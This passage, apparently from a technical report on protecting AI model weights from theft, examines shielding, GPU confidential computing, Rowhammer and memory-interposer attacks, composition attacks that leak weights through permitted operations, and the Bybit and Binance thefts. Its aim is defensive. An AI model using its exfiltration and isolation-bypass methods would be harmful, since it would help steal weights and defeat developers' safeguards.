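The figures for 1,000 machines assume that the attacker can receive every signal separately. They are still relevant to whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, which Thiergart and colleagues leave open. A reduced shield might be enough for a few machines, but a large cluster has much less margin. No realistic amount of shielding protects a key from code that can read it.

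Ordinary shields work poorly against slow magnetic fields. The NSA specification requires only about 20 decibels of shielding at 1,000 hertz, and *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* mentions a magnetic channel that works through a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. Magnetic channels are also among the slowest, so they threaten keys much more than weights.

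A rack also needs openings for power, cooling and data. Engineers can cover air vents with metal honeycomb, which blocks radio waves but lets air through, and bring data in on glass fiber, which doesn't conduct electricity. Power has to come in on metal wires, so filters remove the fast variations in current that a computer's activity causes. Filters can't remove slow variations, because the supply must eventually deliver all the energy the machines use. If the remaining variations carried 10 bits per second, the lower PowerHammer rate, leaking the weights would take over 6,000 years, but leaking a key would take 26 seconds. Batteries or a dummy load can smooth out some of the slow variations if hostile software doesn't control them.

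Protected cabling covers the stretches between buildings. The draft standard calls for hardened conduit and alarms around all traffic from the weight enclave that leaves the secure area, while ordinary rules for such facilities require them only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule makes sense under the hostile-software assumption, because an attacker inside the encryption device could send unencrypted data down a cable believed to be safe. The conduit keeps outsiders from tapping the cable whether or not the encryption works, but the alarms fail if they report to a computer that the attacker controls.

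## Protections enforced by circuits

Unlike shielding and distance, a circuit can stop code on a server from reading weights in that server's own memory, provided it blocks the read whatever instructions the software sends. Accelerator makers sell protections of this kind, but many of them depend on code or settings that somebody can change.

### What could alter a hardware protection

| What enforces the claim | What could alter it | Host-software case | Firmware case |
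|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gates and fuses | Tampering with the chip itself | Holds | Holds |
| Read-only boot code | Nothing, though any flaw in it is permanent | Holds if it has no flaw | Holds if it has no flaw |
| Signed firmware that the maker can update | A stolen signing key, or an error in code the maker has signed | Holds | Fails |
| A setting that the host writes | Privileged software on the host | Fails | Fails |

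Fuses are tiny links that the factory burns to store data permanently. They suit an identity key or a one-way switch, such as one that turns off a debugging port.

Read-only boot code is the first code a chip runs. It is part of the chip's physical layout, so nobody can replace it, even to fix a flaw. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console. The flaw let anyone who could plug in a USB cable run their own code, and NVIDIA could fix it only in chips that hadn't shipped yet.

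Manufacturers can fix flaws in signed firmware, but an attacker can reinstall an old version with a known flaw unless the chip records the lowest acceptable version in fuses. A setting that the host can change, such as the rate limit on a network switch, gives no protection from the host, even when a circuit enforces it.

### Inside a protected accelerator

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial product to offer this kind of protection on GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The protected mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts that machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing it.

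The design has six parts:

1. A hardware identity. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses, and only one small processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. Verified boot. Permanent boot code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next. The host's driver supplies some of these files from unprotected memory, but an altered file fails the check.
3. Attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the code it has loaded. The GPU mixes its fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to make the signing key, so different firmware produces a different key. A program in the virtual machine compares the 64 measurements in the statement with NVIDIA's reference values.
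4. Memory closed to the host. A firewall in the GPU blocks most of its control registers and a protected region of its memory.
5. Encrypted links. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
6. Decryption inside the chip. Encrypted data waits in a shared buffer until the GPU copies it into protected memory and decrypts it.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. In protected mode, 99.78 percent returned zero, but another 1,042 still returned data. NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do.

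The links between GPUs need separate protection because a large model spans many chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves these links unencrypted, so protected traffic has to go through the host, and that the newer B100 encrypts them. It also says that the B100 encrypts its memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) disagree in *CloakLM*, saying that the weights are unencrypted in the memory of both generations because encryption would slow down every read. Whether the memory is encrypted matters much more against someone who can probe the memory chips than against hostile software, because a GPU with encrypted memory still decrypts it for any program that has permission to read it.

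### Who controls the accelerator

A confidential virtual machine keeps out the hypervisor, but it runs its own operating system, GPU driver and model-loading program, which the hostile-software assumption also covers. In NVIDIA's design, the weights are readable inside the virtual machine before they go to the GPU, the driver holds the keys to the encrypted link, and the virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

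NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues note that its memory isolation and its check on which code may run both rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment. A developer could make the virtual machine small, fixed and mathematically proven, but the GPU's isolation should then be credited only if the conditions for verified software are met.

In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) do not rely on the host computer's main processor to protect the weights. They changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that the host handles only encrypted data. The host copies the encrypted weights into the accelerator's memory and instructs the accelerator to run the model. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory, confirms the removal and only then decrypts the weights. If the removal fails, it stops. It encrypts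 each answer before letting the host access the part of memory that holds it. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, these steps generally added less than 0.1 percent to response time.

The team needed no new circuits, which shows that much of the enforcement is in firmware. A circuit blocks the host's requests, but firmware sets which addresses it blocks. The code that starts and manages the accelerator includes a small version of Linux. The design therefore passes the host-software case but fails the firmware case. The SL5 draft requires accelerators to control their own isolation in much the same way, and it acknowledges that anyone who can modify the firmware can turn that isolation off.

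| Claim | NVIDIA's design, host-software case | Design that leaves the CPU out, host-software case | Either design, firmware case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the identity key out of the chip | Holds | Holds | Cannot be judged |
| Only firmware that the maker intended can start | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Nobody can forge the chip's attestation | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The host cannot read the accelerator's protected memory | Fails | Holds | Fails |
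| Nobody on the path can read data between accelerators | Fails on the H100; cannot be judged on Blackwell | Holds if the chips agree on keys without the host | Fails |
| Decryption happens only inside the chip | Fails | Holds if no host ever has the key | Fails |

The identity key is protected from hostile firmware only if the permanent boot code locks the fuses before any updatable firmware starts, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether it does. Attestation fails against hostile firmware because an attacker can take over approved firmware after the chip has measured it. The chip then signs a statement that was true at startup but is now misleading.

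An accelerator could pass the firmware case if its boot code closed the host's route to memory with a latch that no later code could open, and if any reset erased the memory first. Answers would have to leave through a separate, narrow circuit. Neither NVIDIA's design nor Ascend-CC works this way.

Even a perfect attestation is useful only if the computer that checks it is secure. If a key server releases the decryption key to any chip with a valid attestation, an attacker who controls the server can release the key to anyone. The SL5 draft partly avoids this by requiring accelerators to authenticate one another without the host's help. Someone must still list which chips belong to the group, and that list also needs protection from hostile software.

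Another gap arises when the weights are first encrypted. Dhar and colleagues assume that the model's owner does this in a trusted clean room. If an attacker controls the clean room's computer, they can copy the weights before the accelerator receives them. A developer can close this gap by having the accelerators that train the model encrypt the weights before releasing them, with a key that no host ever holds.

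### Permitted operations that leak weights

A circuit that works perfectly will still carry out a harmful request. Suppose a small part of a model has four weights, with 2 and 5 in the first row and 7 and 1 in the second. The accelerator multiplies these weights by an input. The input (1, 0) gives (2, 7), the first column of the weights, and the input (0, 1) gives (5, 1), the second column.

Normally, the result of a multiplication goes straight into the model's next layer, and only the final answer leaves the chip. But if a hostile host can choose the order of operations, it can load the input, run one multiplication and send out the result. Each of these operations is legitimate and necessary for running the model. Encrypting the result doesn't help if the attacker is posing as the customer who holds the key. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current commercial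 accelerators have nothing to prevent it.

Some evidence suggests that a host can interfere with the order of commands on the H100. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's management channel encrypts the contents of commands but leaves the pointers that track them exposed. A hostile host could change these pointers to repeat, reorder or drop commands. This falls far short of stealing weights, but it means that encrypting each command is not enough to protect a sequence of them.

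Ascend-CC proposes that the accelerator check the whole sequence of programs. The model's owner computes a cryptographic checksum over the approved programs in order. After shutting out the host, the accelerator recomputes the checksum and does not decrypt the weights if a program is missing, added or out of place. The check must also cover the data each program works on, since the multiplication in the example is harmful only because of its input and destination.

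The other answer is to join many operations into one large program, known as a fused kernel, so the host has no point at which to interrupt. The developer verifies that the approved programs don't leak data, alone or in combination, and the accelerator runs only those programs. Thiergart and colleagues note that this doesn't require the chipmaker's cooperation but may complicate the developer's software.

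Both answers are promising for a site that serves a finished model, because it performs the same operations for every request. Research is much harder because engineers constantly change training programs, and people who study how a model works need to read its internal values, which looks very much like the attack. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether these checks are feasible for training and research. In the firmware case, both answers fail wherever updatable firmware does the checking.

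### Attacks that need hands on the machine

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. It came weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). Those worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

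All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for under $1,000 with secondhand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. When the processor signs a statement, it repeatedly looks up table entries that depend on the secret signing key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then watched which ones the processor fetched and worked out the key piece by piece. They also had to modify the operating system so that the table would be stored in memory that their equipment could observe.

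The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation on a fully updated machine with Intel's highest trust status. The key let them sign false statements for any computer. They ran GPU programs without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine statement from a GPU in a different machine.

This last result makes the need for physical access less reassuring. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key in a private laboratory and use the key to make a hostile machine look protected, without opening a cabinet in the developer's data center. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only listed processors that are known to be in secure places. A developer that owns its servers can easily draw up such a list, but must keep it out of reach of hostile software.

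Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel said that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. These replies are consistent with the companies' documentation. Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial accelerators are not designed to stop physical attacks either, so in their draft they call for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted. A developer facing the strongest attackers has to use guards and locked rooms to prevent the physical attacks that the chips are not designed to stop.

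### Attacks that software can mount alone

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighboring rows until some of their bits flip. This is called Rowhammer, and it lets software change data it has no permission to write.

Researchers had known about the effect in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) showed it on an NVIDIA GPU, the A6000, a common workstation model. That attack could only damage a model's accuracy. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same effect to take control of the GPU's memory. A GPU stores its page tables, which list the memory each program may use, in its own memory. The researchers got one of their program's entries placed where a bit could be flipped, then flipped it so that the entry pointed to another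 page table. Their program could then rewrite its own permissions and read all of the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights.

The program then took over the host. Many servers have an IOMMU, a circuit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The IOMMU worked correctly, but GPUBreach got past it by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to write and that the driver trusted.

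NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defense. Extra bits repair any single flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect any two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) overcame this by causing far more flips. On the A6000, the count rose from 16 per gigabyte in the first attack to 114,488, so some blocks had two or three flips at once. Three flips in a block can go undetected. When the GPU detects two, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, but an attacker can take over a host with its IOMMU off in less than 1 millisecond. Finding suitable bits took about four days.

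The table compares these attacks with the physical ones. It includes GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, both work only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings.

| Attack | Access needed | Main cost | What the attacker gains | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Hands on a DDR4 server | About $50 in parts | Data from protected memory | Outside the threat model |
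| WireTap (2025) | Hands on a DDR4 server | Under $1,000 | Data from protected memory | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Hands on a DDR5 server, and a modified operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation and signing keys | Outside the threat model |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | An ordinary GPU program, with the IOMMU off | Time on the GPU | The host's memory | Turn on error correction |
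| GPUBreach (2026) | An ordinary GPU program, with error correction off | Time on the GPU | The GPU's memory and the host | NVIDIA might update its notice |
| GPUThor (2026) | An ordinary GPU program, even with error correction on | About four days of searching | The GPU's memory and the host | NVIDIA planned a notice for August 25, 2026 |

Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, this suggests that Google sees little danger, since reporting a serious flaw in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000.

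The largest models run on accelerators with HBM, a different type of memory, and the danger to those accelerators is unproven. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM, and the GPUThor team found none on the HBM cards it tested. But the number of flips found on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little over a year, so these results are weak evidence that attacks on HBM will fail next year. NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

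Partitions within one accelerator are another weak boundary. *PAGE404* (2026) describes how to break the isolation between partitions of NVIDIA's GH200, using the hardware that moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. Its reviewers accepted the finding but wanted a stronger demonstration, such as recovering what a language model reads or writes. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping untrusted programs off any accelerator that holds the weights.

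These attacks add little if the attacker already controls the host. They matter most for designs that rely on a small host whose code has been proven correct, because a researcher's ordinary GPU program could take over that host from the accelerator. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that memory keeps what the code wrote there.

### The mathematics that the circuits rely on

Every part of a protected accelerator relies on signatures and encryption. Sorting controls into physics, hardware and procedure hides this dependence, because a fixed circuit that checks signatures still counts as hardware-enforced even if the signatures can be forged. The hostile-software assumption cannot reveal the problem either, because it includes the assumption that the cryptography is sound.

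In an example from February 2025, Google found an insecure hash in the check on AMD's microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and the maker signs it instead of the whole file. If an attacker can write a different file with the same fingerprint, the maker's signature is valid for that file too. The flaw let attackers load malicious microcode underneath AMD's confidential virtual machines.

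An attacker who can forge firmware signatures can use hostile software on the host to install any firmware. The attacker then controls the firmware as well as the host software, which defeats more than one protection. If the signature check is in permanent boot code, the maker can't switch to a better algorithm without replacing the chip.

Widely used hashes, including MD5 and SHA-1, have failed before. In 2004, researchers showed how to make two files with the same MD5 fingerprint. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used this weakness to forge a certificate that made its code look like Microsoft's. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

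A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that Intel's and AMD's attestation keys use. The US post-quantum standards are meant to resist such machines. If a maker doesn't say which algorithms a chip uses, outsiders can't tell whether a new mathematical discovery affects it. A sorter should record the mathematics each control depends on next to the verdict on that control.

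| Control | Mathematics it depends on | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete wall, air gap or physically slow link | None | Nothing changes |
| Encrypted drive, with the key delivered separately by hand | A secret-key cipher | Anyone with the drive can read it |
| Verified boot | A signature and a hash | Attackers can install their own firmware |
| Attestation | A signature and a hash | Any machine can pose as a protected chip |
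| Encrypted link whose ends agree on a key over the link itself | A key exchange and a cipher | Anyone who recorded the traffic can read it |

Unlike the other protections, an encrypted link can expose past traffic if it is broken. An attacker can record encrypted weights today and read them when a method of breaking the encryption becomes available, if the weights are still worth having.

Separate controls can also fail together if they rely on the same mathematics. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices on each link between sites. The devices come from different suppliers, but if both use the same key exchange, a mathematical discovery that breaks it would defeat both.

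Software can move to the post-quantum standards through an update, but developers who want the newer signatures in a chip's permanent boot code have to ask for them while the maker is still designing the hardware, which Thiergart and colleagues say takes years. Signatures built only from hashes are a cautious choice for boot code, because they depend on fewer mathematical assumptions than the alternatives and a chip may have to rely on them for its whole life.

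## Protections enforced by people

Guards, custodians and technicians have to prevent the physical attacks that chips are not designed to stop by following rules such as "search everyone who leaves". Although an attacker can't reprogram a guard over a network, they can change what the guard sees on a screen.

### What the person sees

Controls that people enforce can be sorted by what the person sees or hears before acting. If hostile software could have produced it, the control is software-dependent, even though a person makes the decision.

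| Purpose | Version that fails | What hostile software can do | Version that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the weight store alone | Two people click "approve" on a screen | Show them a harmless request, or record clicks that nobody made | Two people turn mechanical keys in the same lock |
| Only staff enter | A guard watches a badge log | Show a valid name for anyone | A guard knows the staff by sight |
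| No drives leave | A scanner marks each bag "clear" | Show a saved picture of an empty bag | A guard empties the bag by hand |

The versions in the last column hold in both the host-software case and the firmware case as long as people carry them out properly, but each has limits.

A two-key lock works independently of software only if the keys move the bolt directly. If a computer reads the position of the keys and then releases the bolt, it can also release the bolt without the keys. Keys are also better at controlling when something happens than what happens. For example, if two keys close a switch that connects an export cable, hostile software can use the connection to send the weights instead of the file both people meant to send.

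A guard who knows every face may still not know that someone lost their job that morning. An attacker can delete the news if it arrives by email, so somebody the guard knows has to bring it in person. This is practical for a few dozen staff but not for thousands.

A search by hand can miss a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a compressed copy of a large model. Searches therefore work best where staff have also blocked the ports someone could use to copy data onto such a card.

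### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, a digital currency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, which is meant to stay offline, and at least three people had to sign every transfer out of it. The signers used a web program called Safe{Wallet} to collect the signatures.

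Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack from the altered code:

1. The attackers took over the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer. According to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice.
2. They added code to the program's web page. The page worked normally for everyone else and changed its behavior only for Bybit.
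3. When a Bybit signer opened a routine transfer, the code saved a copy of it and sent a different instruction to be signed.
4. Once the signer had approved, the code put the original transfer back, with the new signature attached, and passed it on to the other signers.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the substituted instruction themselves. The signatures were valid for it, so the network carried it out.

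The substituted instruction, which looked like an ordinary transfer of zero tokens, replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written. This let them empty the wallet.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. He said afterwards that the page had the genuine web address and showed the correct destination, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) reports that thirty minutes after Zhou logged on to approve the transfer, Bybit's chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone.

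The signers had a second screen, because their keys were on hardware wallets, small devices that sign a transaction and can show some of its details. Zhou admitted not checking the data there. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis likewise says in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, that the signers approved the transaction blindly.

That criticism is only partly fair, because the devices might not have helped much. Some hardware wallets can't display this kind of message, and the others would have shown long strings of digits for both the real transfer and the false one. The most important difference was a single field that changed from 0 to 1, and Bybit had signed a genuine transaction with a 1 in that field on January 14. What the other signers saw is less certain than Zhou's account, because Rivas and colleagues had to infer it from the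 code.

Bybit's three-signature rule worked as designed, since three authorized people signed. A fourth signer looking at the same page would probably have signed too. The same could happen at an AI developer. Two employees might approve a request that reads "copy yesterday's test results to the archive", while the machine uses their approval to export the weights. Any approval that people give through a computer, including Anthropic's two-party control, needs checking for this weakness.

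A separate display helps only if people can understand what it shows. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet program, limited to ordinary transfers, so that the device could show the signer a readable request. An AI developer could similarly build an approval device that authorizes only a few operations and describes each in plain words. The device would still be less useful for files, because a person can't tell from a file's name or cryptographic fingerprint whether it contains test results or weights. It would also fail in the firmware case if anyone could update its code.

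### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was four times as large and took months to prepare. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) both draw on the company's own report.

In June 2026, an engineer on Binance's wallet development team tried to download a popular AI coding tool and got a version that hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that an advertisement had placed the fake version above the real one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

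In September, another engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed with a fake company. The engineer met its supposed chief executive by video and, during the second interview, downloaded an assignment that contained malicious code. Binance's security software didn't detect the code. On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Neither account explains exactly what the AI tool did.

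The theft began on October 29. The attackers ran a script from one wallet developer's computer, using credentials they had stolen from the other developer. An internal signing service accepted the first requests, and five wallets lost 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The attackers then stole Bitcoin worth $1.4 billion.

According to the published accounts, nobody at Binance approved a false transfer. The attackers needed only a machine and credentials that the signing service accepted. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance reported no evidence that any wallet key had leaked. An attacker doesn't have to copy a key, including one that decrypts model weights, if a service will use it on request.

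The use of one developer's computer with another's credentials also shows how a two-person rule can fail. A program that counts credentials would have counted two people, although neither developer was taking part.

Binance's response was slow because nobody had prepared for this kind of theft. Staff received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but that did not stop every transfer. They then had to work out new procedures for revoking the permissions the attackers had obtained. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

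A site that holds weights can have a much simpler emergency procedure, which is to pull out the cable. In four hours, an attacker could steal only about 0.7 percent of the one-bit copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model over a link capped at 1 megabit per second, but could steal the whole copy in 33 minutes over an ordinary 1-gigabit link. Staff on the site need to be allowed to pull the cable without asking anyone, because the attacker may control the telephone and email systems they would use to ask.

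### Procedures that need no screen

Some rules depend only on what people can see and touch. Two-person presence, for example, means nobody is ever alone with the equipment. It is stronger than two-person approval because each person watches what the other does. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest clearance to be present at all times in the rooms where protected systems run. The rule works only if both people understand the work well enough to tell, for instance, a network cable from a monitoring cable.

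An attacker can defeat a two-person rule by recruiting both people, but rotating the pairs makes this harder. Suppose a site has 20 custodians and the attacker has recruited two of them. With fixed pairs, those two might work together every day. If staff draw pairs at random, the two have a 1 in 190 chance of working together on any given shift. Staff can do this by drawing names from a box, which avoids the risk that hostile software on a rostering computer will pair the two on the next shift.

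Exit searches cover everyone who leaves, including executives and guards. Entry searches matter too, because a phone or smartwatch can act as the receiver for a covert channel. A search rule with exceptions fails quickly, because a thief will look for someone who is exempt.

When large transfers travel on encrypted drives, each drive needs a number engraved on its case, a numbered seal, and a line in a paper ledger that two people sign whenever the drive changes hands. Regular counts show whether a drive is missing. The seal is needed because counts can't show whether someone copied a drive and returned it.

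Staff should also physically destroy drives when they retire them. When a computer tells a drive to erase itself, the drive's own firmware does the erasing and reports success, so the report may be false. A shredder that cuts the drive into pieces smaller than its memory chips leaves nothing to read, and two people can watch the shredding.

Maintenance brings outsiders close to the weights. The draft requires a custodian with the highest clearance to escort anyone without it, including suppliers' technicians, and to log everything they do. An escort can see which panel a technician opens and which part they install, but not what their laptop does once it is plugged in. It is therefore safer to keep outside laptops out of the room and to destroy failed drives and accelerators on site instead of returning them for repair.

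Finally, staff can inspect the cabling by tracing each cable from end to end and checking it against a paper drawing. This is the only direct check on an air gap. A program that maps the network shows only what the devices report, and hostile software can leave a connection off the map. Port covers with numbered seals make the inspection faster, because an inspector can look for broken seals instead of tracing every cable each day.

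### Failures at nuclear sites

Organizations that handle nuclear weapons have used rules like these for decades, with severe penalties for breaking them. Their record gives some idea of how well people follow such rules.

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to a base in Louisiana for retirement and should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads. The plane stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody realized that the warheads were missing.

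Each missile had a small window through which a person with a flashlight could check the warhead. Air Force investigators found that the crew who took the missiles out of storage, the people who moved and loaded them, and the flight crew had all skipped their checks or done them badly. None of these errors came from a faulty computer display. The navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. Airmen had also replaced the official schedule with an informal one. The investigators blamed a gradual decline in respect for the rules, and the Air Force removed several commanders.

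The other well-known failure was at Y-12, a complex in Tennessee that stores much of the US supply of highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the storage building. They painted slogans on it and hit the wall with hammers.

The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling displays of ineptitude". The activists had set off alarms, but guards were used to false ones. A camera that should have shown the activists had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. Weeks later, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a patrol car before the guards were due to take it, so even the site's tests of its guards were unreliable. The building's thick concrete walls kept the activists away from the uranium.

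These cases don't give a failure rate, because the public doesn't know how many times crews and guards did the job properly. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, give rough figures for nuclear power plants, based largely on expert judgment. They estimate that someone who checks a colleague's routine work against a written list misses about one error in ten, or about one in a hundred if the check involves doing something active, such as taking a measurement.

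If each check misses one error in ten, four independent checks would all miss only one error in 10,000. Checks are rarely independent, though, because people who know that a colleague has already looked tend to look less carefully, as happened at Minot. It helps to give each checker a different task that they can't complete without looking, such as copying the number from a drive's case onto a blank form.

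### Recruitment, coercion and persuasion

Procedures need a separate test against staff whom an attacker has bribed, threatened or planted. Nevo uses the term "candidate placement" for getting an agent hired by an AI company.

The usual defense is vetting, with stricter checks for people who have more access. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights.

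| Level | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
| 5 | The same interviews, special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Employees at every level fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

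A private employer can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use, which generally exclude intelligence files. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether a developer could reach level 5 without the government's help. Nevo suggests that AI companies may need exemptions from employment law and points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent. Nuclear plants must check FBI criminal records and conduct psychological assessments before letting anyone enter sensitive areas alone.

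Even government vetting misses spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Spies are hard to catch partly because they are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign state, and its screening flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest people. It will flag about 50 honest employees and one or two spies. The company can't dismiss all of them, and investigating them takes months. Giving fewer people access to the weights is usually more effective than screening a large number more strictly.

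Vetting also does little against deception. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Binance engineer was disloyal. Looking for a new job is normal, and AI researchers get many offers.

AI may make this kind of approach easier, because an attacker has to win the trust of many people to find one who will help or make a mistake, and a chatbot can keep many conversations going at once. Custodians can protect themselves by refusing to act on any request that reaches them through a computer or telephone, however convincing it is.

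### How people can undo the other protections

People can also defeat controls that no software can change. A technician can connect a capped network to the office network with a spare cable, or replace a fixed-speed transceiver with a faster one. Someone can leave a shielded rack open or drill through a shielded wall. None of these people has to be disloyal, because each action can look like ordinary maintenance.

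Attackers can even use software to cause such changes. Data center technicians get most of their instructions, such as to replace a part or run a cable, from a ticketing program. An attacker who controls that program can write a ticket instructing an honest technician to bypass the capped link. The technician would then be acting carefully on a false request, as Bybit's signers did.

The separation between software and the physical controls therefore depends on how the site issues work orders. Any order to change a cable, filter, door or chip that a protection relies on should come on paper from someone the technician knows. A second person should compare the finished work with the approved drawing before the equipment goes back into use.

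## Two published control lists, sorted

Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force have each published a list of controls for protecting model weights. Anthropic's list describes measures it uses today, while the task force's list describes what developers would need by 2028 or 2029 to withstand the strongest state attackers. Neither organization sorts its controls by what enforces them, so this report sorts them below, based on the published wording. Neither has endorsed the results.

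A published description of a control often fits several designs. The control gets a verdict of "holds" or "fails" only if all of those designs would get that verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is "cannot be judged".

### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's stricter set of protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic adopted these protections for Opus 4 as a precaution because it had not established whether the model needed them.

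The ASL-3 security measures are meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Anthropic excludes state attackers who target the company, as well as insiders who can get access to the weights. A verdict of "fails" therefore doesn't mean Anthropic missed its own goal.

Anthropic describes a few of its more than 100 new controls in detail. It calls its egress bandwidth controls "preliminary", but expects the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other software. It doesn't say whether a program, a switch or a fixed circuit enforces the limits. In its February 2026 risk report, it calls them "network-level restrictions", which sounds more like a setting than a circuit. This is too little detail to judge the control, but it probably depends on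 correct software.

Anthropic also rents much of its computing. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a blog post, argues that weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Its claim that Anthropic broke its own policy depends on a disputed reading of that policy, but its argument about hosting is sound. On rented machines, a limit may be a setting in the provider's software, which the customer usually can't inspect.

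Two-party control requires an employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires after a limited time. A program checks the key, records the approval and enforces the time limit, so hostile software can grant access without a key, an approval or a time limit.

Binary allowlisting lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. It fails because the device's own operating system does the checking. Anthropic claims only that it helps block less sophisticated malware.

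Signed commits are code changes that carry a developer's digital signature. An attacker can't forge the signature, but hostile software on the developer's laptop can use the key to sign a change the developer never saw, as Bybit's signers approved a transfer they hadn't seen. Anthropic also requires extra reviews of some changes, but reviewers read the code on screens the attacker controls.

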